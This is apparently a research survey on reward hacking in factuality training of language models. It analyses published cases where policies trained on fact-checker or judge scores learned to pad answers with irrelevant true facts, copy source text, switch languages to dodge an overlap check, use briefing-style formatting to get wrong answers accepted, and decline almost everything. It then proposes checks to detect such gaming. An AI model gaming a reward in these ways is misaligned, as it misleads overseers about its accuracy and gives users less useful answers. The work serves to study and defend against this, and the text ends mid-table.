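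The lead is 0.76 points on 177 questions, and it depends on how one averages. *Mask-DPO* defines the score as the share of correct facts among all facts, but the printed *FActScore* percentages don't match the printed counts. They are probably averages over answers, which give a short answer as much weight as a long one. Dividing the supported claims by all claims gives a different order:

| *FActScore* on the ANAH questions | Before training | FactTune | Ordinary DPO on ANAH-v2 labels | Mask-DPO |
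|---|---|---|---|---|
| As printed | 19.4% | 22.7% | 23.4% | 25.6% |
| From the counts | 21.8% | 24.4% | 23.1% | 24.1% |

By the second method, FactTune beats ordinary DPO and is slightly ahead of Mask-DPO, whose gain over the starting model shrinks from 6.1 points to 2.3. Neither way of averaging is wrong, but an argument meant to rule out gaming shouldn't depend on which one is used. On the biographies, Mask-DPO leads FactTune by either method.

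Training on *FActScore*, as FactTune does, raises that score less than Mask-DPO's training on something else. This is surprising if *FActScore* measures accuracy well on these questions. One explanation is that its verdicts are noisy here, perhaps because Wikipedia covers the subjects poorly. That would make it a weak reward for FactTune, but also a weak check on Mask-DPO.

An appendix to *Mask-DPO*, worded more cautiously than the main text, describes the improvement as "somewhat exaggerated" because the same model built the training pairs and reviewed the results. It also says that the risk of reward hacking remains.

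The overlap extends to the annotator's training. Both the training and the test questions come from the ANAH-v2 data, and Gu and colleagues note that the annotator was trained specifically on it. In *ANAH-v2*, they say only that they kept their test sentences out of the first of the three training stages. The annotator may therefore have seen many of the 177 test questions, with answers by other models and labels from its earlier versions.

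### Results that rest on the annotator alone

*Mask-DPO* argues that the two evaluators agree, then uses only the annotator in its remaining experiments. Several of the paper's broader conclusions depend on the annotator.

Gu and colleagues conclude that adding topics to the training data helps more than adding questions per topic. With the same number of questions, three questions on each of 894 topics gave a score of 65.0%, and one question on each of 2,682 topics gave 69.0%. Using all three questions on all the topics gave 77.5%. The conclusion may well be true of real accuracy, but a policy that was learning what the annotator accepts would also benefit from seeing the annotator's verdicts on more topics.

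The comparison with *FLAME* has a similar weakness, because only Mask-DPO was trained on this annotator's labels. The annotator gives Mask-DPO 77.5%, a policy trained by the *FLAME* method 63.0% and FactTune 56.8%. On the same questions, Mask-DPO's lead over FactTune was only 2.9 points when measured with *FActScore*, compared with 20.7 points with the annotator. No *FActScore* result is reported for *FLAME*.

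The most ambitious claim is that factuality tuning changes what the model knows. Gu and colleagues sampled up to 256 answers per question from the policy before and after training, and kept the answer the annotator scored highest.

| Answers sampled | 1 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.79% | 73.38% | 76.30% | 76.93% | 79.42% | 80.98% |
| After Mask-DPO | 70.67% | 89.80% | 90.53% | 92.81% | 93.47% | 94.09% |
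| Gap, in points | 22.9 | 16.4 | 14.2 | 15.9 | 14.1 | 13.1 |

They contrast this with earlier work on mathematics, where the scores before and after training converged as the number of samples grew. This suggests that training only made correct answers more frequent, since the original model could also produce them given enough attempts. In their own results a gap remains, and they take it as proof that training changed the model's knowledge.

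The gap shrinks from 22.9 points to 13.1, although some of this is unavoidable as the scores approach 100%. A bigger problem is that the annotator both selects the answers and grades them. Suppose all 256 answers to a question were equally accurate, and the annotator's scores varied around the true value with a standard deviation of 10 points. The selected answer would then score about 28 points too high on average. Larger samples are more likely to include an answer that the annotator overrates, and a policy that had learned to write such answers would stay ahead at every sample size. We would expect the gap to persist if the policy had gained knowledge, but also if it had become better at writing short, safe or vague answers.

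### Selecting with one measure and grading with others

The best-of-36 test in *ANAH-v2*, described earlier, avoids this problem because the annotator only selected the answers, and Gu and colleagues graded them with four other measures. These were natural language inference; QuestEval, which compares texts by generating questions about them and checking the answers; BERTScore, which compares meaning using a language model's internal representations; and ROUGE-L, which measures shared wording.

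| | InternLM2-7B, before | InternLM2-7B, re-ranked | LLaMA2-7B, before | LLaMA2-7B, re-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | 25.00 | 37.01 | 31.25 | 36.03 |
| QuestEval | 37.33 | 38.89 | 37.84 | 38.50 |
| BERTScore | 83.57 | 84.57 | 83.76 | 84.45 |
| ROUGE-L | 20.55 | 22.39 | 19.34 | 21.92 |

Scores improved in all eight comparisons. If the annotator had only selected answers that it overrated, there would have been no reason for the other measures to rise. Its labels therefore contain information about which answers agree with the evidence.

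The evidence used for selection and grading still overlaps. The annotator reads the reference document when it selects an answer, and the measures compare the result with the correct answer, the document or both. An error in the document could therefore affect both the selection and the grade.

Re-ranking is also a much less demanding test than training. It selects from answers that an unchanged model already writes and can make any one of them at most 36 times as likely, whereas training has no such fixed limit.

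## What have models learned to do when trained on a fact-checker's score?

Models trained on automatic judgements of accuracy have learned to leave things out, change the subject, copy their source text and format wrong answers so that a judge accepts them. The evidence ranges from careful measurements to a few lines in an appendix. The best-documented case comes from Meta, where researchers trained the same model with several versions of a factuality reward and compared the results.

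### True statements that don't answer the question

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) observed that reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, make more factual errors than ordinary ones. (The binary check came from a different team, whose first author is also called Chen.) On six sets of long-answer questions, evidence supported 44.7% of the claims by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and 55.0% of those by its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. The team suspected that reinforcement learning on mathematics and code had neglected factual accuracy, so they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason about factual questions, using GRPO with a reward based on VeriScore.

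Checking an answer's claims against Google results took the original VeriScore program about two minutes, which is too slow for online training, so the team wrote a parallel version that takes under five seconds. The full reward is

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{I}\,[\,y \succ y_{\text{ref}}\,]$$

where $F$ is the number of supported claims in the answer $y$ and $T$ is the number of all its claims. The first term is close to factual precision. The second pays for detail, with less for each additional claim. The third adds $\mu$ if a judge prefers the answer to the reference answer $y_{\text{ref}}$, which the original model wrote. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

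Suppose a user asks who a certain lawyer is, and the policy samples three answers. The short one makes 4 claims, all correct. The long one makes 40, of which 30 are correct. The third says a little about the lawyer and then a lot about the law, and all 40 of its claims are correct. If the judge prefers only the long answer to the reference, the rewards are:

| Weights | Short, 4 of 4 correct | Long, 30 of 40 correct | Off the subject, 40 of 40 correct |
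|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda = 0$, $\mu = 0$ | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| $\lambda = 0.01$, $\mu = 0$ | 0.82 | 0.77 | 1.01 |
| $\lambda = 0$, $\mu = 0.1$ | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| $\lambda = 0.01$, $\mu = 0.1$ | 0.82 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| $\lambda = 0.1$, $\mu = 0.1$ | 0.96 | 1.18 | 1.35 |

The relevance term raises the long answer's score above the short one's, but the answer about the law in general scores highest in every row. A bonus of 0.1 can make up for a difference in precision of at most ten points.

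The "+1" in the first term prevents division by zero, but it also means that this term already rewards some detail. An answer whose claims are all correct scores $F/(F+1)$, which is 0.5 for one claim, 0.8 for four and 0.98 for 49. An answer with no claims scores 0. A policy therefore can't get a full score with one safe sentence, whereas it could under a plain ratio.

The team trained models with five settings of the weights. The table gives averages over the six question sets. GPT-4o determined the win rate by comparing each trained model's answers with those of the original model.

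| Reward | Factual precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance ($\mu = 0.1$) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three ($\lambda = 0.01$, $\mu = 0.1$) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
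| All three, more weight on detail ($\lambda = 0.1$, $\mu = 0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Training on precision alone raised precision by 24.7 points and produced answers with more supported claims, but GPT-4o preferred the original model's answers more often than not. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking, with some of the new facts less relevant to the question.

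The rise in supported claims is surprising, because the paper's introduction warns that a precision reward makes answers shorter and less detailed. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which uses the method as a baseline, also gives overly short answers as the reason for the extra terms. The "+1" may explain why this didn't happen here. The model did lose detail before reinforcement learning, when the team fine-tuned it on the most precise of ten sampled answers to each question. That raised precision to 55.9% but cut supported claims from 23.5 to 17.5.

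A small reward for detail made the problem worse. Precision and the number of claims both rose, while the win rate fell to 36.9%. The rise in precision is surprising, because one would expect a bonus for making more claims to reduce it. The team found that the answers contained more general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question. Such statements are easy to get right, so adding them raises both precision and the number of claims.

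The clearest example comes from an early experiment. When asked who Leon Wildes is, the model replied that he is an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The answer omitted what Wildes is best known for, which is defending John Lennon against deportation. It scored well on precision and detail but contained almost no information about Wildes.

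The ANAH-v2 annotator would probably count most of the sentences in that answer as hallucinations, because a reference document about Wildes wouldn't cover immigration law in general. A web search, by contrast, can confirm a true statement on any topic.

Adding the relevance term to precision raised the win rate to 54.4%, with a loss of only 1.6 points of precision and one supported claim per answer. It is not obvious why so small a bonus was enough, since the digression scores best in every row of the worked example. GRPO compared only four answers to each question, and a policy that seldom digresses completely will usually produce four answers of similar precision, so the bonus determines which of them training favours. If this is the reason, the term works by keeping the policy from learning to digress early in training, and it might not correct a policy that had already learned to do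 so.

With the larger weight on detail, supported claims reached 44.2 and the win rate again fell below half. This setting also encourages riskier guesses. For the long answer above, with 30 correct claims out of 40, adding another claim raises the expected reward if it is more than 73% likely to be correct. A detail weight of 0.01 lowers that threshold to 72%, and a weight of 0.1 lowers it to 65%. In the ablation, unsupported claims rose from 12.8 at a weight of 0.01 to 17.0 at 0.1.

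The problem also appeared in offline training, when the team ran DPO on 3,700 preference pairs ranked by VeriScore precision. Because more precise answers tend to be shorter, they used only pairs whose lengths differed by no more than about 10%. The resulting model nearly matched the best online one on precision (67.8%). Controlling length kept its answers detailed, with an average of 25.7 supported claims, but its win rate was 37.8%. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues credit both the reward and the online method for GRPO's better result. Online training on precision alone reached a 43.5% win rate, so of the 16.6 points between DPO and their main model, about 6 could come from the change of method and 11 from the relevance term.

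### How much the Meta results can support

The drop in win rate is stronger evidence than the rise in precision. The precision figures are partly circular because VeriScore provided both the reward and the test. The team reduced the overlap by using Llama-3.3-70B to extract and verify claims in training and VeriScore's own fine-tuned models in the test, but both versions search Google and follow the same general procedure. The drop in win rate doesn't have this problem, because nothing in the first two rewards trained the policy to lose comparisons judged by GPT-4o.

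A judge may also score an answer full of specific details higher even when many of them are wrong, so a more accurate model could lose because its answers are plainer. That might explain part of the fall to 43.5%. It fits the fall to 36.9% less well, because those answers made slightly more claims in total than the original model's (48.8 compared with 45.6).

The remedy is less well supported than the diagnosis. The 54.4% is an average of results ranging from 47.1% on Factory-Hard, a set of difficult questions checked by people, to 65.2% on LongFact. A language model wrote the training prompts after seeing other LongFact questions as examples, so LongFact is the test most like the training. Without LongFact, the average is 52.3%.

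No person checked any of the answers, because the team considered human verification too expensive. At the *FActScore* price of about 4 dollars per answer, checking 100 answers from each row of the ablation would have cost 2,400 dollars. Raters could have determined whether the supported claims were true and marked the irrelevant ones at the same time.

The one pair of answers printed in full, about Bellevue Hospital in New York, shows both a gain in accuracy and some padding. The original model made up many details, and listed the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine as one of the hospital's psychiatrists. The trained model dropped almost all of the invented material and gave the street address, the founding as an almshouse in 1736 and the link with New York University. It also repeated the address, and several of its sentences end with a remark that contains nothing to check, for instance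 that a busy emergency department indicates a critical role in urgent care. Such remarks don't lower the VeriScore result. The original answer has very few of them, although only a count over many answers could show whether the difference is typical.

### Saying less and copying the source

Image-captioning models have also learned to avoid errors by saying less. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) used GRPO to train a captioning model on overall scores from 0 to 10 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave its captions. Training quickly raised the reward and reduced hallucinations, but the captions became much shorter and omitted more of what was in the picture. The effect was stronger when Gemini had no reference caption to compare with.

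The shorter captions scored lower on a separate benchmark of captioning ability. The score for stating how many objects are in a picture fell from 44.1 to 31.1 with no reference caption, and to 37.0 with one. The average over all categories fell from 69.5 to 65.8 with no reference caption, and to 67.9 with one. The reward in this experiment was a general quality score, so the judge could have penalised omissions, but it evidently didn't penalise them enough.

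Gemini also counted the hallucinations and missing facts in the main test, so the same model was again used for both training and evaluation. However, three experts reviewed about 300 of its labels and agreed with 87% of them. The increase in missing facts that Gemini reported is also unlikely to come from sharing the reward's tolerance for omissions, since that would probably make it undercount them.

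A hallucination detector was the reward in *An Industrial-Scale Insurance LLM Achieving Verifiable Domain Mastery and Hallucination Control* (2026), which makes this the closest case to training on an annotator. The detector, Vectara's HHEM, judges whether a source document fully supports a summary. The developers describe a sequence of loopholes and patches:

1. With a reward based only on the detector, the model copied text from its prompt word for word.
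2. After they added a penalty for overlapping wording, it mixed Chinese and English, which the overlap check didn't catch.
3. After they required one language throughout, its answers fell into repetitive patterns.
4. They then added a penalty for repetition.

A copied passage is faithful to its source, so the detector made no mistake in the first step. The reward didn't require the model to write anything of its own. A policy can copy only if the document is in its prompt, as in summarising or answering from retrieved pages. A policy that answers from memory, like the one in *Mask-DPO*, would have to raise its score some other way.

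The developers don't report how often any of this happened. They report that the detector measured a hallucination rate of 0.6% for the final model and 2.8% for the model it was built on, but they trained on that score. In a blind comparison on real insurance questions, a larger version of their model had a factuality rate of 92.5%, against 89.6% for a general model fine-tuned on the same business data. This is better evidence, although it reflects all of the specialised training, not just the detector reward.

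### Formatting that a judge mistakes for accuracy

Jinyan Su's *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes a case discovered by accident. The project aimed to teach models to decline unanswerable questions without losing other abilities, and it compared four reward mixtures on four base models. In the question-answering part, GPT-4o received the policy's answer and the known correct answer, and the policy earned a reward if GPT-4o marked its answer correct.

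Fifteen of the sixteen runs looked normal. The exception was a run that trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on question answering alone. The same model looked normal when the training mixture also included mathematics and questions it should decline.

For about 400 training steps, GPT-4o marked around 5% of the model's answers to SimpleQA as correct. Within a few hundred more steps, the figure rose to about 95%. SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions that wasn't part of the training, so the sudden jump made Su suspicious. Su then checked whether the model's responses contained the correct answer at all.

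| 150 questions, end of training | Marked correct by GPT-4o | Contained the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, original model | 5.3% | 8.0% |
| SimpleQA, trained on question answering alone | 31.3% | 6.7% |
| HotpotQA, trained on question answering alone | 50.7% | 16.0% |

On SimpleQA, 85% of the answers that GPT-4o accepted from the trained model didn't contain the correct answer. Text matching can miss correct answers that are worded differently, but it would do so for the original model too. The post doesn't explain why the figures in the table are so far below the 95% in the training curve, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but all the figures show an effect in the same direction.

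The model had learned to write longer answers laid out like a briefing, with headings, lists and bold text. More than half included a section of invented background, and none of these changes brought the answers closer to the correct ones.

The judge also made mostly the same mistakes on every run. Su ran it five times on the same SimpleQA answers. It accepted between 32% and 34% of them each time, and almost all answers got the same grade in every run. A majority vote over repeated runs, like the one used to label the ANAH-v2 data, would have kept nearly all of these errors.

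To test whether formatting was the cause, Su asked GPT-4o to rewrite other models' answers in a more structured style without changing the content, and then judged them again. The share marked correct rose by 7 to 13 points, and by 12 to 17 when a stronger model did the rewriting. Su concludes that the judge is biased towards structured text. But the rise could also have come from the rewriting model correcting some answers, which a stronger model would do more often. Repeating the text match on the rewritten answers would have shown whether this happened.

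The gamed model's rewritten answers only partly fit the explanation. They lost 1 to 5 points in three of four comparisons, as expected if the model had already found the style the judge scores highest, but gained 10 points in the fourth.

This judge was given the correct answer and still accepted answers that lacked it, so a reference text alone isn't enough to protect a judge from bias. However, headings and lists are features of a whole answer, so an annotator that labels single sentences is less exposed to this trick.

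Su later switched to a much shorter judging prompt and reports no gaming in many further runs. But only one run in sixteen had shown gaming before the change. If that were the true rate, twenty runs in a row would be clean 28% of the time even if the judge had not improved.

### Are invented citations a reward hack?

A reward that counts sources without any check that they exist would favour a model that invents them. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, asks whether this explains why language models make up references. Naboulsi pre-registered the study, publishing the predictions and the analysis plan before collecting any answers.

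The design is meant to show whether models invent citations out of ignorance or because training rewards it. Of its 900 questions about American case law, science and medicine, a third have a well-known source, a third have a source so obscure that the model is unlikely to remember it, and a third have no source. If models invented citations only out of ignorance, they should behave much the same way in the last two groups, since they have little or no chance of recalling a real citation in either. Naboulsi predicted that if training rewards invention, fabrication would rise most steeply on the questions with obscure sources.

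The twelve models came from three families, each at four stages: before any training to follow instructions, after fine-tuning on example answers, after preference training, and at release. On the obscure questions, the estimated share of answers with at least one invented citation rose from 4.8% at the first stage to 56.7% at the last. It rose about as steeply on the well-known questions, so the prediction of a steeper rise on the obscure ones failed. The odds on the obscure questions grew by an estimated extra factor of 1.09 per stage (95% interval 0.98 to 1.21), and this factor was 0.93 after Naboulsi added three more models.

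The timing also suggests that the reward was not the main cause. Compared with the first stage, the odds of fabrication were 10 times as high after fine-tuning on example answers, and 17 times as high both after preference training and at release. Most of the increase happened before the models were trained on any preference data or reward.

The wording of the prompt had the largest effect. When it asked for at least two citations, fabrication in the trained models rose from 34.2% to 73.7%. When it asked for a longer answer without mentioning sources, the rate was 45.5%, so length explains only part of the increase. In the three original base models, asking for citations lowered fabrication from 9.0% to 0.8%, mostly because they stopped citing anything. A fourth base model, added later, behaved like the trained models.

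Naboulsi also built a simple stand-in for a careless evaluator, which scored answers on surface features of their citations, such as how many there were and whether the authors and journals looked plausible, without checking whether the cited works existed. Such an evaluator rewards the number of citations. It preferred the released model's answer to the base model's in 86% of all pairs, but in only 52% of pairs with the same number of citations, though nearly all of those pairs were ties.

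Naboulsi answers the title question with "possibly, but not proven". A model that has learned to follow instructions will try to supply citations when asked, and if it can't check them, it will invent some even if no reward encouraged it to. Only an experiment that changes the reward during training could distinguish this explanation from one based on the reward, and Naboulsi's experiment compared finished models.

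The absolute rates are rough. A language model with web search decided which citations were fake. Checked against 150 labels by Naboulsi, the only human annotator, this process caught 78% of the invented citations. It also became more likely to label a citation fake partway through the study, although tests found no sign that this affected the comparison between training stages. The differences between prompts are too large to be easily explained by errors of this size.

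### Sentences with nothing to check

Given the incentives, a policy trained on an annotator's labels would be expected to replace errors with No Fact, hedged or unverifiable sentences, but no published experiment seems to have counted such sentences before and after training.

In some studies, the scores can't show whether sentences with no factual statement became more common after training. *Mask-DPO* merges No Fact with No Hallucination in its results. In *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (2024), the policy checks its own statements against a reference document, after a filter removes every sentence that contains no factual statement.

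The developers of *ClaimDiff-RL* took the risk seriously enough to guard against it. They name hedging as a common form of reward hacking, and tell the judge to treat it as an error when the image supports a definite statement. They also count phrases such as "possibly" or "A or B" in each caption and reduce the reward once there are more than a small allowance:

$$R \leftarrow R \cdot \exp\big(-c \cdot \max(0,\; n_{\text{amb}} - n_{\text{free}})\big)$$

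Here $n_{\text{amb}}$ is the number of ambiguous phrases, $n_{\text{free}}$ is the length-dependent allowance, and $c$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty suggests that the developers saw or expected hedging, but their main results measure hallucinations, omissions and length, so they don't show how much hedging the reward had caused.

The nearest before-and-after comparison is in *Machine Bullshit* (2025), but its model was trained to satisfy users rather than a fact-checker. On the Marketplace benchmark, vague qualifiers ("weasel words") became 26.8% more frequent after training, empty rhetoric 39.8% and unverified claims 55.6%. The increases on two other benchmarks were between 4% and 10%. Training can therefore make a model's writing vaguer and emptier when the reward doesn't penalize this. The result doesn't carry over directly to an annotator that counts unsupported claims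 as hallucinations, because training on its verdicts would reduce unverified claims and might increase or reduce weasel words and empty rhetoric.

In *Features as Rewards* (2026), training barely changed the number of falsifiable claims per answer, which averaged 63.6 before and 63.4 after. The reward came from signals inside the model that indicate likely hallucinations, and the researchers counted claims because they worried that the policy would learn to make fewer of them. If it had replaced many of its errors with opinions or courtesies, the count should have fallen. But the count doesn't detect opinions added to the existing claims, and it treats an obvious claim the same as an informative one. A policy trained on an annotator's labels could also behave differently, because an annotator sees only the text and not the model's internal activity.

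## How can a real gain be told from a gamed one?

A rising score can come from better answers or from answers that merely suit the annotator, so a developer needs measurements that don't depend on the reward. The table lists seven checks, roughly in the order a developer would run them. The early ones use labels and answers the developer already has. Human checks cost far more, so they come late, after the earlier checks have shown where to look. The last check needs checkpoints (saved copies of the policy) from many points in training, so the developer has to plan it before training starts.

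| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Share of each label before and after training | Errors that give way to No Fact sentences | Sentences that the annotator mislabels |
| Numbers of correct and incorrect claims | Gains that come only from leaving things out | Easy claims that replace useful ones |
| Length and relevance | Short, padded or off-topic answers | Errors in answers that stay on the subject |
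| A second evaluator with other evidence | Quirks of one model or one source | Errors and incentives that both evaluators share |
| Short questions with known answers | Whether the policy knows more or only declines more | Changes in long answers |
| Blind human checks of passed sentences | Errors that get past the automatic checks | Rare errors and omissions |
| Reward against held-out accuracy over training | The point at which the two separate | Faults that the accuracy test shares with the reward |

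All of these comparisons should start from the model as it was just before training on the annotator's labels. Many methods first fine-tune the policy on example answers, which can change it a great deal. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained and compared five factuality-tuning methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. With one method, FAITH, the average biography shrank from 274 words to 3. The whole drop came from fine-tuning on short example answers, and the length stayed at 3 words during the reinforcement learning that followed. Anyone comparing only the first and last models would have wrongly attributed the drop to the reward.

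### What the labels and counts show

Suppose an annotator labels a policy's answers to the same questions before and after training.

| Label | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| No Hallucination | 450 (45.0%) | 420 (52.5%) |
| No Fact | 50 (5.0%) | 220 (27.5%) |
| Contradictory | 200 (20.0%) | 60 (7.5%) |
| Unverifiable | 300 (30.0%) | 100 (12.5%) |
| All sentences | 1,000 | 800 |
| Score | 50.0% | 80.0% |

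The score rises by 30 points, although the answers contain 30 fewer supported sentences. The share of supported sentences rises only because the total falls. The answers also contain 340 fewer flagged sentences and 170 more No Fact sentences, so sentences with nothing to check may have replaced up to half of the missing errors.

If we exclude No Fact sentences, the score rises from 450/950 = 47.4% to 420/580 = 72.4%, a gain of 25 points. Five of the original 30 points therefore came from counting No Fact sentences as successes. This assumes that these sentences contain nothing to check. Some may be vague claims that the annotator should have flagged, and the labels alone can't show how many.

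Counting individual claims gives more detail than counting sentences. In the tests by Amatya and colleagues, FAITH had the highest factual precision on biographies, at 37.4% compared with 35.1% for the untrained model. But its biographies averaged 0.4 supported claims, compared with 12.0 for the untrained model. On general instructions, most of FAITH's answers contained no claims. Its precision there was 10.1% if those answers scored zero and 78.1% if they were left out.

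Amatya and colleagues found a much better pattern when they compared a published model trained with FactAlign, a method that uses labels for both whole answers and single sentences, with its starting model on 190 prompts. Claims per answer barely changed, from 46.0 to 45.2, while supported claims rose from 30.5 to 32.4 and unsupported ones fell from 14.7 to 12.0. Leaving claims out can't by itself increase the number of supported ones, though the added claims could still be obvious facts. When the team used the method to train a smaller model, without the general-purpose data of the original recipe, the combined score for precision and detail fell.

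### Length and relevance

A developer can test whether the policy has only learned to stop earlier by cutting the original model's answers to the length of the trained model's and scoring them again. If the shortened answers score as well as the trained model's, the gain may come from length alone. Developers can also easily control length in advance by using only preference pairs of similar length, as Chen and colleagues and the Meta team did.

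Checking relevance means asking whether each true claim helps to answer the question. The Meta experiments used the win rate to check this for whole answers. Amatya and colleagues checked it claim by claim, using a language model to remove supported claims unrelated to the prompt. Removing those claims lowered precision for the methods that write long answers, by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on general instructions.

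One of their examples resembles the answer about Leon Wildes. The team retrained the method of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, at first without the relevance term, and asked the model about a garden designer named Diego Suarez. It replied that it had no information about him and then described what garden designers do. This answer scored 0.93 out of 1 on the precision part of the reward.

Amatya and colleagues treat answers with supported but irrelevant claims as reward hacking, but their figures for the untrained model make this doubtful. In a second run with the full reward, the relevance filter removed 1.1 supported claims per biography from the trained model's answers and 1.4 from the untrained model's. On general instructions, it removed 4.4 and 4.0 respectively. The model therefore wrote irrelevant claims before training, and training hardly changed how many. This run used only about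 a tenth of the original number of training steps, so a full run might have increased the number of irrelevant claims.

The filter makes mistakes too. When two people checked a sample, they agreed with 99% of its decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of its decisions to remove one. The real loss of precision from irrelevant claims is therefore smaller than the loss measured with the filter.

### A second evaluator

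A second evaluator, like the *FActScore* test that Gu and colleagues added in *Mask-DPO*, is most useful if it uses a different model and different evidence. The choice of evidence can affect the score more than the training does. When Amatya and colleagues checked the same biography claims against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points for the methods that write long answers, and the ranking of the models changed. The model trained with Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' method scored slightly below the untrained model with web evidence but significantly above it with Wikipedia. The result for KnowRL, another of the five methods, is much firmer because the model trained with it scored significantly below the untrained model with both sources.

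Agreement between two evaluators only helps to rule out errors that they don't share. If they use different models and the same documents, agreement makes it less likely that the gain comes from one model's misreadings. If they use similar models and different documents, agreement makes it less likely that the gain comes from gaps in one source. In either case, the policy may still have improved its score by dropping difficult claims. Human checks can start with sentences on which the evaluators disagree, but they should also include some on which the evaluators agree, because any shared errors will be among them.

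Human judgements can also share evidence with an evaluator. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues, 2026) scored 15,000 answers on scientific topics with two metrics. Both used the same program to extract claims, but one checked them against a single survey paper and the other, VeriScore, against the web. Their scores correlated at only 0.22. In a human study of 958 claims, VeriScore agreed with people's judgements on 69% and the other metric on 61%. Corrected for chance, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, these figures become 0.27 and 0.05.

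VeriScore looks better because its verdicts match people's more closely, but the people in the study had mainly read the same search results VeriScore used. Abu Ahmad and colleagues warn that this shared evidence may explain the closer match. A human check of a trained policy has the same weakness if the checkers see only the annotator's reference document.

Evaluators with similar accuracy can also be wrong in opposite directions. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) compared five evaluators with human labels on a collection of existing datasets. On one set of dialogue summaries, all five had a balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on supported and on unsupported claims) of 68% to 72%, but three underestimated how many claims were unsupported and two overestimated it. But when the human labels showed a statistically clear difference between two systems, none of the evaluators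 reversed their order. Automatic evaluators may therefore be adequate for detecting large differences between ordinary models. The result is less reassuring for a policy trained against an evaluator, because none of these systems had been.

Even a single evaluator's results can vary between runs. Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, and it extracted the same list of claims from fewer than half of them. Both checkpoints should therefore answer the same prompts, and the evaluator should score their answers in one session with the same evidence.

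### Testing the evaluator on answers of known quality

A developer can find out what an evaluator rewards by giving it answers whose faults are already known. In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) start with a correct answer and have a language model write a faithful paraphrase and four versions with more and more altered facts. A good metric should rank the five by how many facts were altered. To check the method, two people compared 100 of these texts with versions written by a human expert, without knowing which was which, and rated 85% of the pairs as ties. Metrics that split an answer into claims tracked the number of errors better than language models asked for an overall judgement.

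That test covers false statements but not evasive ones. *EditPropBench* (2026), a benchmark for editing scientific manuscripts, adds deliberately useless outputs, including an empty document, a text with extra hedges and no real changes, and a text cut off early. It sets limits in advance on how well each may score. For a hallucination annotator, a developer could edit the original answers to delete the errors, replace them with opinions or add courtesies. If the second evaluator rewards these changes as much as the annotator does, its agreement with the annotator on the trained policy is weak evidence of a real gain.

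Some popular metrics fail this kind of test. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) appended the fragment "the document discusses" to summaries. This raised scores on four of the six metrics they tested by 0.1 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, about as much as human corrections of real errors did. One of the four was MiniCheck, the small fact-checking model that also struggled with complex reasoning.

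The fragment hardly affected the scores from GPT-4o-mini, which simply rated each summary. But the model sometimes relied on facts learned in training instead of the source. When the source contradicted well-known facts, it rated a true but unsupported summary above a supported one in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% when the source was accurate. A developer might therefore use this kind of judge to detect padding, but not to check whether answers follow such a source.

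### Short questions with known answers

Short questions remove most of the uncertainty about evidence, because the correct answer is known in advance. The developer should report correct, wrong and declined answers separately. KnowRL shows why. Its reward gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. On 500 SimpleQA questions, Amatya and colleagues confirmed the published improvement of the released model:

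| SimpleQA, 500 questions | Before KnowRL | After KnowRL |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 2.0% | 5.7% |
| Questions declined | 10.2% | 93.0% |
| Correct answers | 9 | 2 |
| Wrong answers | 440 | 33 |

Accuracy nearly tripled because the model attempted only 35 questions, not because it had learned more answers. It got two right, too few to support a percentage. Still, it gave 407 fewer wrong answers and only seven fewer correct ones. A model that is right 2% of the time should decline nearly every question, so many users would prefer the trained version. But calling the change a gain in knowledge is misleading. Requiring an answer to every question, as Chen and colleagues did on PopQA, separates what a model knows from how readily it declines.

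These tests are sensitive to style and to the choice of grader. In the reproduction, the model trained by the method of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues answered 23.1% of TruthfulQA questions correctly, compared with 41.6% for the untrained model. But accuracy had already dropped to 23.6% after fine-tuning on example answers, before any reinforcement learning. Grading with a different language model changed up to a third of the TruthfulQA grades, although the large drop remained. A jump in accuracy is worth checking by searching the answers for the correct text, which is how Su exposed the formatting trick.

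### Blind human checks

People should concentrate on sentences that the annotator passed, since a gamed policy's errors will mostly be there. Suppose they read the 220 No Fact sentences from after training in the worked example and find unsupported claims in 88 of them, or 40%. Those 88 sentences now count as errors, and the score falls to

$$\frac{420}{580 + 88} = 62.9\%$$

The gain over the earlier 47.4% is 15.5 points. That is about half of the 30-point gain measured with the annotator, and 62% of the 25 points that remained after excluding No Fact sentences.

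This comparison is still unfair because people have looked for hidden errors only in the trained policy's answers. The table shows how the gain changes when they check answers from both checkpoints. Its last two rows also assume that some of the sentences labelled No Hallucination are wrong.

| What the checks find | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in 40% of No Fact sentences, after training only | 47.4% | 62.9% | 15.5 |
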